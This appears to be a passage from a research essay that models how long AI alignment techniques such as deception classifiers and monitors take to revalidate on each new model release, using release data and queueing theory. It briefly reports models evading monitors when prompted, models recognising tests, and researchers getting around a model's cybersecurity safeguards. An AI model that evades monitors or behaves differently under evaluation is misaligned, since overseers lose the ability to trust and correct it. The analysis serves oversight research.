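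The developer usually can't tell whether a technique still works on a new model without running the tests. But it would probably not switch off a monitor on release day because the test results are out of date. The team would move the deception classifier to the new model, leave it on, and check it when there is time. The technique is then in use but not validated, so by the definitions used here it is not deployed, and leaving it on doesn't change coverage. The time-to-deployment model therefore needs two more quantities, the share of time the technique is in use, which is 100% in this case, and the share of time it works.

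If R is fixed and shorter than G, each generation ends with a technique that the team has tested and, where necessary, repaired. The next release breaks it with probability q, and it then stays broken for R months. So

working share = 1 − q × R/G

This treats an unreliable validation as a broken technique, which is somewhat pessimistic. With R = 3, G = 6 and q = 1/2, the technique is always in use, works 75% of the time, and has valid test results 50% of the time. Carry-over therefore adds 25 percentage points of protection, but it also means the developer unknowingly runs a broken technique a quarter of the time.

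When R is at least G, carry-over only postpones the loss. Nobody ever completes the repair, so the technique keeps working only if no release breaks it, and the chance that it still works after k releases is (1 − q)^k. With q at 0.2 and a release every two months, that chance is 26% after a year.

Whether an untested technique is better than none depends on what else relies on it. A broken deception classifier that raises no alarms looks exactly like a working one attached to an honest model. Carrying the classifier over does little harm if the developer keeps all its other safeguards, but it could easily be worse than switching the classifier off if the developer gives the model more freedom because there are no alarms.

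Developers' rules for reassessing models allow some carry-over from earlier assessments, although they concern a model's overall risk and not individual techniques. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the developer need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. According to the evaluation, the weakness of this approach is that a jump in capability may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules its main risk reports every three to six months rather than by release. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis for a publicly released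 model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed, so a series of small improvements could be released between reports without one. Each release may still come with its own system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests.

The European code is stricter. It lets a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". One condition for this is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor differences. A new frontier model will rarely qualify, since developers release frontier models largely because they score higher. The code still lets a developer keep any parts of an old assessment that remain appropriate, though deciding which parts do is a matter of judgement.

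Outsiders mostly can't see how much unchecked carry-over happens. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model being served is the one that was evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while moving it through several versions of its model. The paper used only public documents and ordinary access, so it shows that outsiders couldn't detect a lapse but doesn't show that lapses are common. This also affects G, because companies can change filters, instructions and request routing without announcing a new version. When they do, the interval between announced releases overstates how long a validation has to last.

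A milder way to save time is to test less thoroughly. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A team that shortens R to fit inside G may increase its measured coverage while each validation provides weaker evidence.

### Holding the release until the technique passes

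A developer can also hold back the new model until the technique passes validation on it. Users then stay on the old model, where the validation still holds. Coverage is 100% for any R, and the whole shortfall becomes a delay in release.

How much delay depends on whether the developer goes on building the next model in the meantime:

- If development continues and R is shorter than G, each model comes out R months late, but the releases stay G months apart.
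- If development continues and R is longer than G, validation becomes the bottleneck. With R = 3 and G = 2, a team that always turns to the newest finished model releases one every three months and skips one model in three.
- If development of the next model stops until the current one is out, releases come G + R months apart. With both at three months, the developer halves its pace.

Variation in R makes the bottleneck worse, because one slow validation delays the models behind it. If R averages more than G, the backlog grows until the developer skips models or slows down.

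The nearest real case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned training run while staff validated safeguards on smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by several weeks. Because OpenAI held back training as well as the release, the case mixes the first and third kinds of delay.

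However, OpenAI did not hold the release until every technique passed. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says the company reran its old tests for known ways around the safeguards and added new rounds of testing. It also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still released the model, with monitoring in place, because it judged that the safeguards together were sufficient.

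Holds may not become general practice either. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed in 2026, for some weeks, while US officials reviewed security risks. The delay was therefore not to revalidate an alignment technique. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training, according to Axios. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, though it remains free to pause if it chooses. The European code does require a hold when a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine the earlier safety case, because the developer must finish a full assessment before putting the changed model on the market. But the code is voluntary, and the overall risk can be assessed as acceptable without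 revalidating each technique.

A hold also protects only the people who are waiting for the release. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that Anthropic started using a first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it publicly four months later, and argues that the delay did more harm than good. For coverage, a model's generation starts on the day staff begin to use it, because it is already their current model. OpenAI addressed this for Astra with an alignment evaluation that could block internal use as well.

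### Starting before the release

The same months between finishing a model and releasing it can give the validation team a head start. Let h be the number of months before release at which the team gets access. With a fixed R shorter than G, the technique is missing for only the last R − h months of the work, so

coverage = 1 − (R − h)/G

until h reaches R, after which coverage is 100%. For the technique, a hold of h months is equivalent to early access of h months. The difference lies in who bears the cost, since a hold makes users wait for a model that would otherwise be out.

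Early access helps less when R exceeds G, and how much it helps depends largely on staffing. A single team that switches to each new model as soon as it gets access still has only G months per model, because access to the next one also comes h months early. If R is fixed and at least G, that team never finishes, however large h is. Benefiting from the head start requires a second team, so that one can finish work on the current model while the other starts on the next. Each model then gets up to G + h months of work.

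The next table shows the effect for the four-step revalidation averaging three months, with a release every three months.

| Head start (months) | Coverage, one team | Coverage, overlapping teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 42% |
| 2 | 52% | 65% |
| 3 | 57% | 82% |

The first month of access roughly doubles coverage, even for one team. Further access can raise a single team's coverage to at most 57%, which is p, the chance of finishing within one generation. With monthly releases that maximum is 5%, so a month's head start raises one team's coverage from 1% to 5%, while overlapping teams reach 15%.

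These figures assume that the model the team gets early is the one the developer releases. If the developer keeps training it during those months, some of the early results may need repeating, and h shrinks to the time since the last change that affects them. Outside researchers often get a model only on release day, which makes their h zero, so the same technique can have quite different coverage depending on whether the developer's own staff maintain it.

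## Theory: when the expected wait is infinite or a technique never deploys

A technique that always needs longer to revalidate than any generation lasts will never deploy. When revalidation times or release dates vary, the outcome is harder to see, and the expected wait can come out as infinite for two quite different reasons. It helps to keep three outcomes apart:

- Deployment is certain and the average wait is finite, but long. The 161-month wait for 12 months of undivided work with fall-backs every three months was of this kind.
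- Deployment is certain, but the average wait is infinite. Every technique gets there in the end, and most may get there quickly, but a few take so long that no finite average exists.
- The technique may never deploy, however long people wait. The average is then infinite too, because some of the waits have no end.

A funder who sees that a technique's expected wait is infinite might drop it, even though it has an even chance of deploying within three months.

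### Fixed and redrawn difficulty

Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, study computer jobs that begin again after every failure, such as a file download that breaks off. Under the RESTART policy, the computer retries the same job, which is as long as before. Under REPLACE, it takes another job of the same kind, with a new length. For an alignment technique, RESTART means that the difficulty is fixed, so if revalidation needs seven months on this model, it will need seven months on the next. REPLACE means that R is drawn again for every new model.

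Suppose only revalidation remains, R is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months (a constant chance of finishing), and fall-backs occur at random at rate λ. If R is drawn again after each fall-back, this is the single memoryless stage from before, and the expected wait stays at three months whatever the value of λ.

With fixed difficulty, a technique that needs r months waits (e^(λr) − 1)/λ months on average. That wait grows exponentially with r, while the share of techniques with such a long r shrinks exponentially, so the result depends on which of the two is faster. Averaging over all techniques gives

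W = 3/(1 − 3λ)

as long as fall-backs are more than three months apart on average. The wait is four months when they come every 12 months, six when they come every six, and 12 when they come every four. At three months or less, it is infinite. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* gives the same condition for exponential times in general: the mean is infinite exactly when failures are at least as frequent as completions would be without them.

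In the borderline case, where R and the gaps between fall-backs have the same distribution, the average number of attempts is infinite, whatever the shape of that distribution. A remark by Asmussen and colleagues leads to a simple argument for this. After n fall-backs, the technique is still waiting only if its R was longer than all n gaps. R must then be the longest of n + 1 independent draws, and each draw is equally likely to be the longest, so the chance is 1/(n + 1). The average number of attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which has no finite sum.

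They also prove that with fixed difficulty the total time is heavy-tailed whenever the difficulty has no upper limit, meaning that the chance of still waiting falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In the example with fall-backs every three months, 17% of techniques are still waiting after one year, 2.3% after ten years and 0.25% after a hundred. With fresh draws, the figure is 2% after one year and practically zero after ten. Yet the medians are close, at 2.6 months for fixed difficulty and 2.1 for fresh draws. The mean for fixed difficulty is infinite because the years from 10 to 100 add nearly seven months to it, the years from 100 to 1,000 add about seven more, and so does each tenfold span after that.

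R probably has an upper limit, which makes the expected wait finite but heavily dependent on that limit. The expected wait is 21 months if no revalidation can take more than two years, and 57 months if the limit is five years. Without any limit, only about three techniques in 10,000 would need more than two years, so the whole difference comes from cases that a forecaster will almost certainly never have observed. Jelenković and Skiani (2012), in *Distribution of the Number of Retransmissions of Bounded Documents*, analyse similar limits for data sent over unreliable connections. They find that the number of attempts still follows a slowly falling curve over most of its range, and that the exponential drop often starts only at very small probabilities.

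Jelenković and Tan (2007), in *Characterizing Heavy-Tailed Distributions Induced by Retransmissions*, explain that infinite means can arise even when document sizes follow a bell curve. They recommend checkpoints even for small and medium-sized downloads if the connection fails often. Checkpoints also work for revalidation. If the team can save its results halfway through, so that a new model destroys only the current half, the expected wait with fall-backs every three months drops from infinite to six months.

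Fixed difficulty suits techniques whose slow part depends little on the particular network, such as a red-teaming protocol that prescribes a set number of expert hours or a monitoring scheme that needs a slow outside review each time. Fresh draws suit techniques that depend on a given network's internals, such as the deception classifier.

Most real techniques are probably a mixture. If revalidation has a fixed part averaging a months and a redrawn part averaging b months, both exponential, the expected wait is

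W = (a + b)/(1 − λa)

Only the fixed part appears in the denominator, so only it can make the wait infinite. If each part takes 1.5 months and fall-backs occur every three months, the wait is six months. A forecaster choosing where to look for data should therefore look at the steps that are slow on every model.

With fresh draws, a technique that has missed five models has the same prospects on the sixth as a new one, whereas with fixed difficulty it is probably a slow technique. In the borderline example, the chance of success is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second if the first failed, then 1/4, and so on. Huillet and Möhle (2022), in *On Bernoulli trials with unequal harmonic success probabilities*, study independent attempts whose chances fall in this way and find that eventual success is certain but the number of attempts is heavy-tailed. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from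 the failures alone whether the technique was always hard to revalidate or whether successive models are making it harder.

### Chances that shrink too fast

If the chances fall faster than that, the technique may never deploy. (Some techniques may also simply not work on any model. Those put a ceiling on the chance of deployment, and no schedule changes it.) Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances of finishing revalidation within the first generation, the second, the third and so on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of never deploying is

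(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × ...

*Estimates for probabilities of independent events and infinite series* (Grahl and Nevo, 2016) gives the criterion, which is close to the classical Borel–Cantelli lemma. When every p is below one, eventual success is certain if and only if the chances add up to infinity. This holds for any constant chance, however small, and for chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It does not hold for chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which leave a 50% chance of never succeeding.

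Accelerating releases can produce chances that fail the test. An example is the four-step revalidation from the previous section, which takes three months on average, when its duration is drawn afresh for each model and generation k lasts 3/k months.

| Generation | Length (months) | Chance of finishing in time | Chance of having deployed by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 14% | 63% |
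| 3 | 1 | 4.6% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| All later ones | shrinking | 2.3% in total | 66.0% |

The chances add up to only 0.80, and multiplying the chances of failure together gives a 34% chance that the technique never deploys. From the sum alone, we can tell that this chance is at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%, and, by another of Grahl and Nevo's results, below e^(−0.80), or 45%.

This schedule eventually becomes absurd, with a release every three days after a year. That hardly affects the answer, because a technique that misses the first three generations, which take five and a half months, has only a 4% chance of ever deploying. If releases stopped accelerating after the third generation and stayed a month apart, deployment would be certain again, but a technique that had missed the first three would wait another 21 months on average.

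The 66% of techniques that do deploy are also eventually lost for good. A technique's chances of working on each successive model have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma it works on only finitely many models. The average technique works on 0.8 models over the whole future.

These chances depend only on the ratio of G to R, so models that get harder to validate have the same effect as faster releases. If G stays at three months while the average R grows to six months on the second model, nine on the third and so on, the chance of never deploying is again 34%. R could grow like this if more capable models need longer tests, or if they get better at recognising tests and the team has to build more realistic ones.

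The problem disappears if R shrinks in step with G. The chance of finishing is then 57% in every generation, deployment is certain, and the expected wait is 3.2 months, compared with 4.3 months without acceleration. A smaller reduction in R may not be enough. If the average R falls only with the square root of k while G falls with k, about 8% of techniques never deploy. For a four-step revalidation, deployment stays certain only if G/R halves no faster than once per 16-fold increase in the number of releases. A later section examines the evidence on whether automated testing can keep R in step with G.

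A developer could pass the test more easily by leaving one three-month gap every year, even if it accelerated its other releases. The technique would have a 57% chance in each of those gaps, so the sum would be infinite.

The criterion requires independent attempts, and fixed difficulty violates that condition. Suppose releases come exactly three months apart and each technique has a fixed R, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of three months. Averaged over techniques, the chance of success is 63% for every model, so the sum of these chances over models is infinite, but the 37% of techniques with an R above three months never deploy. If releases were instead random with the same average spacing, every technique would eventually get a long enough gap and deploy, though the average wait would be infinite.

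Even that reassurance can fail if random releases accelerate. Asmussen, Ivanovs and Rønn Nielsen (2015), in *Time Inhomogeneity in Longest Gap and Longest Run Problems*, model a fixed-length job with random failures that become more frequent over time. Completion stays certain only if the failure rate grows no faster than about the logarithm of elapsed time, divided by the length of the job. For a three-month revalidation, the average gap between releases can shrink to about 1.2 months after one year, 0.6 after ten and 0.4 after a hundred. A release rate that grew in proportion to time would eventually exceed this limit, and one that grew exponentially would exceed it sooner. They also find that the range of growth rates with certain completion but an infinite average wait is very narrow, so a slightly faster acceleration can take a technique from a finite average wait to a real chance of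 never deploying.

Releases that invalidate earlier validations are not clearly becoming more frequent. Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?") that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the following months, while OpenAI's interval went from 46 days to 51. But many of these releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of earlier models, and the gaps between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company. If a repackaged model mostly leaves old validations intact, q falls as the number of releases rises, and the fall-back rate may hardly change.

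### Deployment by a deadline

Most people who ask for a forecast have a date in mind, and a deadline avoids the infinities. With regular releases and a fresh draw of R for each model, the chance of deploying at least once within 12 months is

1 − (1 − p)^(12/G)

For the four-step revalidation, the total chance of success is 96% when G is three months, 86% when it is two and 44% when it is one. More frequent releases give the team more attempts (four, six and 12), but each attempt is so much less likely to succeed that the total chance falls.

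The next table compares several of the cases. The first three rows have random fall-backs every three months on average and an exponential R. The last two have the four-step R with a fresh draw for each model. R averages three months in every row, except that the limit in the second row changes the average very slightly.

| Case | Mean wait (months) | Median wait (months) | Deployed within 12 months |
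|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 3 | 2.1 | 98% |
| Fixed difficulty, two-year limit | 21 | 2.6 | 83% |
| Fixed difficulty, no limit | infinite | 2.6 | 83% |
| Monthly releases | 21 | 14.8 | 44% |
| Releases 3/k months apart | infinite | 2.8 | 66% |

The mean is a poor guide here. Two cases have the same mean of 21 months, but a typical technique deploys in under three months in one and takes more than a year in the other. Removing the two-year limit changes the mean from 21 months to infinity but doesn't change the other columns. Simulation doesn't help, because the average of any finite number of runs is finite. For fixed difficulty with no limit, that average typically rises by about seven months with every tenfold increase in the number of runs, which a forecaster who does only one batch wouldn't notice.

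A median is much safer because it stays the same however long the slowest half of the waits are, but this also means it gives no information about how long they are. In the last row, the median is under three months even though a third of techniques never deploy. If more than half never deployed, there would be no finite median. So a forecast should give a median together with the probability of deployment by one or more dates. Asmussen and colleagues make a similar point about jobs abandoned at a time limit, where the useful number is the chance of running past the limit.

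The forecaster also has to specify whether the technique must be in use on the forecast date or only have deployed by then, because a technique that deployed during the year may have since dropped out of use. On the last day of the 12 months, just before the next release, the chance that it is in use is only p, which is 57% for releases three months apart, 28% for two months and 5% for one month.

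## Observation: how long generations last and how long revalidation takes

The examples so far used round numbers for the generation length G and the revalidation time R. Developers publish their release dates, so G is easy to measure once a forecaster has decided what counts as a new generation. Depending on that decision, G can range from about six days to more than a year. The definition of R is clear enough, but hardly anyone reports it.

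### Releases across the industry

The interval between releases is shortest when every major release by any developer is counted. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship language models from seven developers and reports an average gap between releases of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026) counts at least 42 flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and ten Chinese developers in the first 265 days of 2026, or about one every six days.

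One developer's release doesn't change another developer's model, so the industry's release pace is a poor guide to how long a validation lasts. If we used that pace to set G at a week, almost no technique could deploy. Segreto attributes most of the industry figure to the growing number of competitors. Seven developers that each release a model every 56 days together produce one every eight days.

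The gaps between releases at single developers are longer, though they have also shrunk. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to mid-July. OpenAI's was 103, 52 and 35 days over the same periods. Part of the decline came from companies releasing improvements in small steps instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change each company can make only once.

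### Flagships at one developer

By Sullivan's figures for Fast Company, Anthropic speeds up to a flagship release every 26 days in the second half of 2026, while OpenAI slows slightly to one every 51 days. The companies' own release dates show how much these figures depend on what counts as a flagship.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest date on which it may retire each current model. That date is one year after release, so the release dates can be calculated from it. Between Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Anthropic released a model in its two most capable lines on general sale, Opus and Fable, every 35 days on average. Counting Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, as a flagship would lower that average to 26 days. Fable 5.2 followed 48 days after Opus 5.5. Counting only Opus and Fable models, releases have barely sped up. The gaps that ended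 in the first half of the year averaged 41 days, and those since have averaged 38.

OpenAI's 51-day figure likewise includes GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. The full list of dates is on endoflife.date, a tracker that volunteers can edit, and OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms the main ones from July to September. Counting only the top general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, 6 Astra and 6.2 Astra) gives an average gap of about 67 days in the first half of 2026 and 69 in the second.

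These dates support Sullivan's finding that the time between wholly new flagships barely changed. They also count against 新智元's explanation that the pace of releases comes from AI's growing share of the research. 新智元 cites Anthropic's report that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, but the gap between Anthropic's top models hardly changed over those months. Work on those models began earlier, so any effect may come later, but the release dates provide no evidence of it yet. Commercial motives also affect the dates. A Gartner analyst told Sullivan that laboratories time releases to protect market share and shape investors' expectations, and both companies hope to list their shares within a year.

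The dates also show how regular releases are, which affects coverage. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between releases is 0 for a perfectly regular schedule and 1 for a random one. It is 0.48 for Anthropic's seven gaps between Opus and Fable releases in 2026, and 0.35 for OpenAI's last seven gaps between top models, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025. Seven gaps give only a rough estimate, but both schedules look closer to regular than to random. With R fixed at 30 days and no early access, Anthropic's gaps would have allowed 34% coverage, compared with 24% for a regular schedule with the same average gap and 47% for a random one. OpenAI's would have allowed 55%, the same as a regular schedule.

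### One product line at a time

A new release doesn't always replace a developer's earlier models. If the deception classifier has been validated on an Opus model, that result isn't invalidated when Anthropic releases a new Haiku, its smallest and cheapest kind of model. The table therefore lists each model line separately. It omits the Mythos models, which have the same release dates as Fable except for an early preview.

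| Anthropic releases | Models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 57 days |
| Fable | 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 77 days |
| Sonnet | 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 112 days |
| Haiku | 4.5 (October 2025), 5.5 | about a year |
| Opus and Fable together | eight models | 40 days |
| All four lines in 2026 | twelve models | 25 days |

The 25 days in the bottom row are the time between new models. A finished validation lasts two to four times that long for most lines, and far longer for Haiku. But a team that has to cover every line may have to finish validating Opus before it can start on Sonnet.

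A model line can also turn over in a week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Without early access, a technique that takes more than a week to revalidate could not have been deployed on GPT-6 Sol while it was current.

Some models change without getting a new name. OpenAI offers programmers a model, "chat-latest", that tracks the one in ChatGPT. According to the *Changelog*, OpenAI released or updated "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, an average of 44 days apart. A team that watched only for new model names would have missed all three updates.

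### New base models and gains in capability

A base model is the network produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before the developer adapts it into products. Several releases can share a base model, and outsiders often can't tell which ones do. Version numbers are a rough guide. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in just under 13 months, and Anthropic took about as long to go from Claude Opus 4 to its first model numbered 5. But version numbers can mislead. Sullivan classes SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 as a wholly new flagship despite its number, and describes GPT-6 Sol and Luna as faster, cheaper models that bring Astra's advances to everyday use.

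Generations can also be measured by what models can do rather than by their names. Tunguz, an investor who follows the scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis gives to new models, finds that large gains of three to five points arrive about once a quarter, with smaller gains in between. Segreto prefers to track the length of task that a model can finish on its own. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. By both measures, models seem to change substantially every three or four months. Both measures are based on the best model from any company, so one developer's models probably make such jumps somewhat less often.

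### Retirement and use

Old models stay available long after their successors arrive. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and the 2025 models it has retired so far lasted 12 to 14 months. In early December 2026, customers can still use six versions of Opus. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-5.1 in April 2027, after nearly 17 months.

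Model retirement matters most to people who build safeguards from someone else's model. Suppose a team fine-tunes an OpenAI model to make a monitor. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as their base model. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to create new versions. After that, the team can keep using its monitor until OpenAI shuts down the base model, but it can't make a replacement the same way, however much time it has left.

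Users switch models much sooner than developers retire them. Vercel sells a gateway through which programmers send requests to many developers' models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports Vercel's November 2026 finding that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, more than half of the gateway's language-model requests went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it had switched to another.

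Clubic warns that these figures cover only Vercel's customers, who chose a tool that makes switching easy. Newer models also aren't necessarily more capable. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) reports that 56% of the text passing through the gateway in September went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tunguz finds that 84% of the text on OpenRouter, a similar service, goes to models below the state of the art.

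The six-week half-life is also not a generation length, because techniques remain validated on a model after users leave it, and six in ten of the teams that switched went to a different developer. The usage data are more useful for correcting coverage, which counts every day equally. Suppose generations last 12 weeks, revalidation takes six, and use halves every six weeks from launch (ignoring the initial rise). Coverage is 50%, but two-thirds of the use comes in the first six weeks, before revalidation finishes, so the technique protects only a third of the use.

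### Which clock suits which technique

The right way to measure a generation's length depends on what would make a validation unreliable. For some techniques, any change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) would do so, while for others it would take a rarer event.

| Technique | Event that threatens the validation | Recent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads a model's internal activity | New weights in that line | 57 days (Opus), 77 (Fable), about 67 (OpenAI's top model) |
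| Method for training a model to behave well | New base model | About a year |
| Evidence that a model can't evade its monitors | Large gain in capability | Three or four months |
| Monitor built from a separate model | Retirement of that model | 12 to 17 months |
| Outside service that supports every major model | Any major release | Six to eight days |

The classifier is given a short obsolescence timescale because even modest extra training may change the signal it relies on. A training method has to be rerun for every product, and each result has to be tested. But a method that worked on one product of a base model will probably work on the next, so it is mainly at risk of becoming obsolete when the base model changes.

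Evidence that a model can't evade monitors depends on the model lacking certain abilities, so it remains largely valid for a cheaper version with no new abilities. A much more capable model may undermine it, even if both models were built from the same base. The separate monitor's retirement sets only an upper limit on how long the evidence lasts, since the monitored model will change several times before then.

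The right invalidation probability q also depends on the choice of clock. A 40-day clock on which one release in five undoes the validation gives the same fall-back rate as a 200-day clock on which every release does. Combining the q from one clock with the interval from another gives the wrong rate. For example, if every new base model breaks a technique, and a forecaster combines that q of 1 with the 40-day gap between Opus and Fable releases, the forecast will contain nine fall-backs a year instead of about one.

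### How long testers get

Most of the durations that developers and governments publish are for the time testers have with a whole model before release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from several months to days. Most of the known testing periods from 2026 are a few weeks long.

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, as the legal publication Lawfare described in October. The review that delayed GPT-5.6 was an early version of this process. The newsletter codingwithroby reports that a small group of trusted partners got the model on 26 June under the White House's voluntary review. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability 13 days later, on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms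 that OpenAI staggered the release at the government's request. As noted earlier, the European code's figure for most model evaluations is at least 20 business days.

Access rules of this kind affect the head start h more directly than they affect R. If a nearly final model must be ready 30 days before release so that officials can examine it, the developer's teams can use that time to revalidate their techniques. Some teams already seem to finish before release. For example, OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour was part of Astra's launch on 3 September, at least for some kinds of request. Outside researchers gain nothing unless the developer includes them, and an access period of "up to 30 days" can turn out to be 13 days.

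The time spent testing a model is an imprecise measure of how long it takes to revalidate a technique. Testers examine many risks, often in parallel, so revalidating one technique may take much less than the whole testing period. It may also take longer, because the period may not include retraining a classifier on the new network or connecting it to the system that serves users. Testing periods also end when the model is released, whether or not the testers have finished, so the little time that the 2025 report shows OpenAI allowed is a poor guide to how much the work required.

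Tests also become obsolete. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports in its annual index that models now reach the top scores within months on evaluations meant to stay difficult for years. A team whose test has become too easy has to write a harder one before it can revalidate anything, so R should include that work.

One episode comes closer to a direct observation. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon then found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to codingwithroby, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that it says stops the technique more than 99% of the time.

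Anthropic built, tested and installed a replacement safeguard in at most 19 days. The work itself may have taken less time, since Anthropic spent part of that period waiting for the government to lift the controls. But this was one safeguard against one known attack, and the company had lost its best product until the problem was solved. An ordinary revalidation covers a broader question and is usually less urgent.

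Two weeks to two months seems a reasonable range for R when the concept carries over and the team has a test suite ready, though the upper end is little more than a guess. The range overlaps heavily with the 40 to 77 days between top models. This makes forecasting difficult because a technique that takes a month to revalidate could be in use for much of each year, while one that takes two and a half months might never deploy.

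### Replaying old conversations

Automated alignment researchers (see the next section) might shorten R considerably. OpenAI already uses a simpler aid, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), to preview how a new model will behave with real users. Staff take recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, and replace the old model's reply with one from the new model. Automated graders then count how often the new replies show bad behaviour.

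OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Across all releases it studied, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, the forecast would typically be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

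OpenAI also tried predicting each new model's behaviour from the old model's rates, as a developer does when it carries over an old result without checking it. For behaviours whose frequency changed by half or more, replay was substantially better at predicting both the direction of the change and the new rate. In a separate test on 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so a team relying on the older model's results would have been too optimistic.

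Replay saves time because most of the work happens once, when OpenAI builds the system. Each new model then needs fresh conversations and computing power, but OpenAI can reuse the graders for known problems. This reduces the fixed part of R, the part that can make the expected wait infinite. OpenAI reports the method's accuracy but not how many days it saves.

Replaying conversations also makes the tests harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests. A team whose tests were easier to recognise might have to use part of R to disguise them.

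Replaying ordinary conversations would work well for measuring the deception classifier's false alarms, because they contain very little deception, but that same rarity makes it harder to measure how many deceptions the classifier catches. If deceptions occur 10 times in 100,000 messages, a million replayed messages contain about 100, enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. At one in 200,000, the lowest frequency that OpenAI expects its method to measure, there would be only five. Somebody would also have to find these cases without using the classifier, and OpenAI's graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in later models. For now, the team still needs deliberately constructed tests, and OpenAI also presents replay as a supplement to adversarial testing.

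Outside teams can use a weaker version. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The estimates are still informative, but making them requires access to the new model.

### Repeating only the affected tests

A team can also save time by repeating only the tests that a change could have affected. Software build tools have long done this. They record which files each part of a program depends on and rebuild only the parts whose files have changed. A record for an alignment technique would list what each test result depends on, such as the model's weights, the developer's instructions to the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it. When one of these changes, the team would repeat only the tests whose results depend on it. If a validation consists of ten three-day tests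 run one after another, and a change affects two of them, R falls from 30 days to six.

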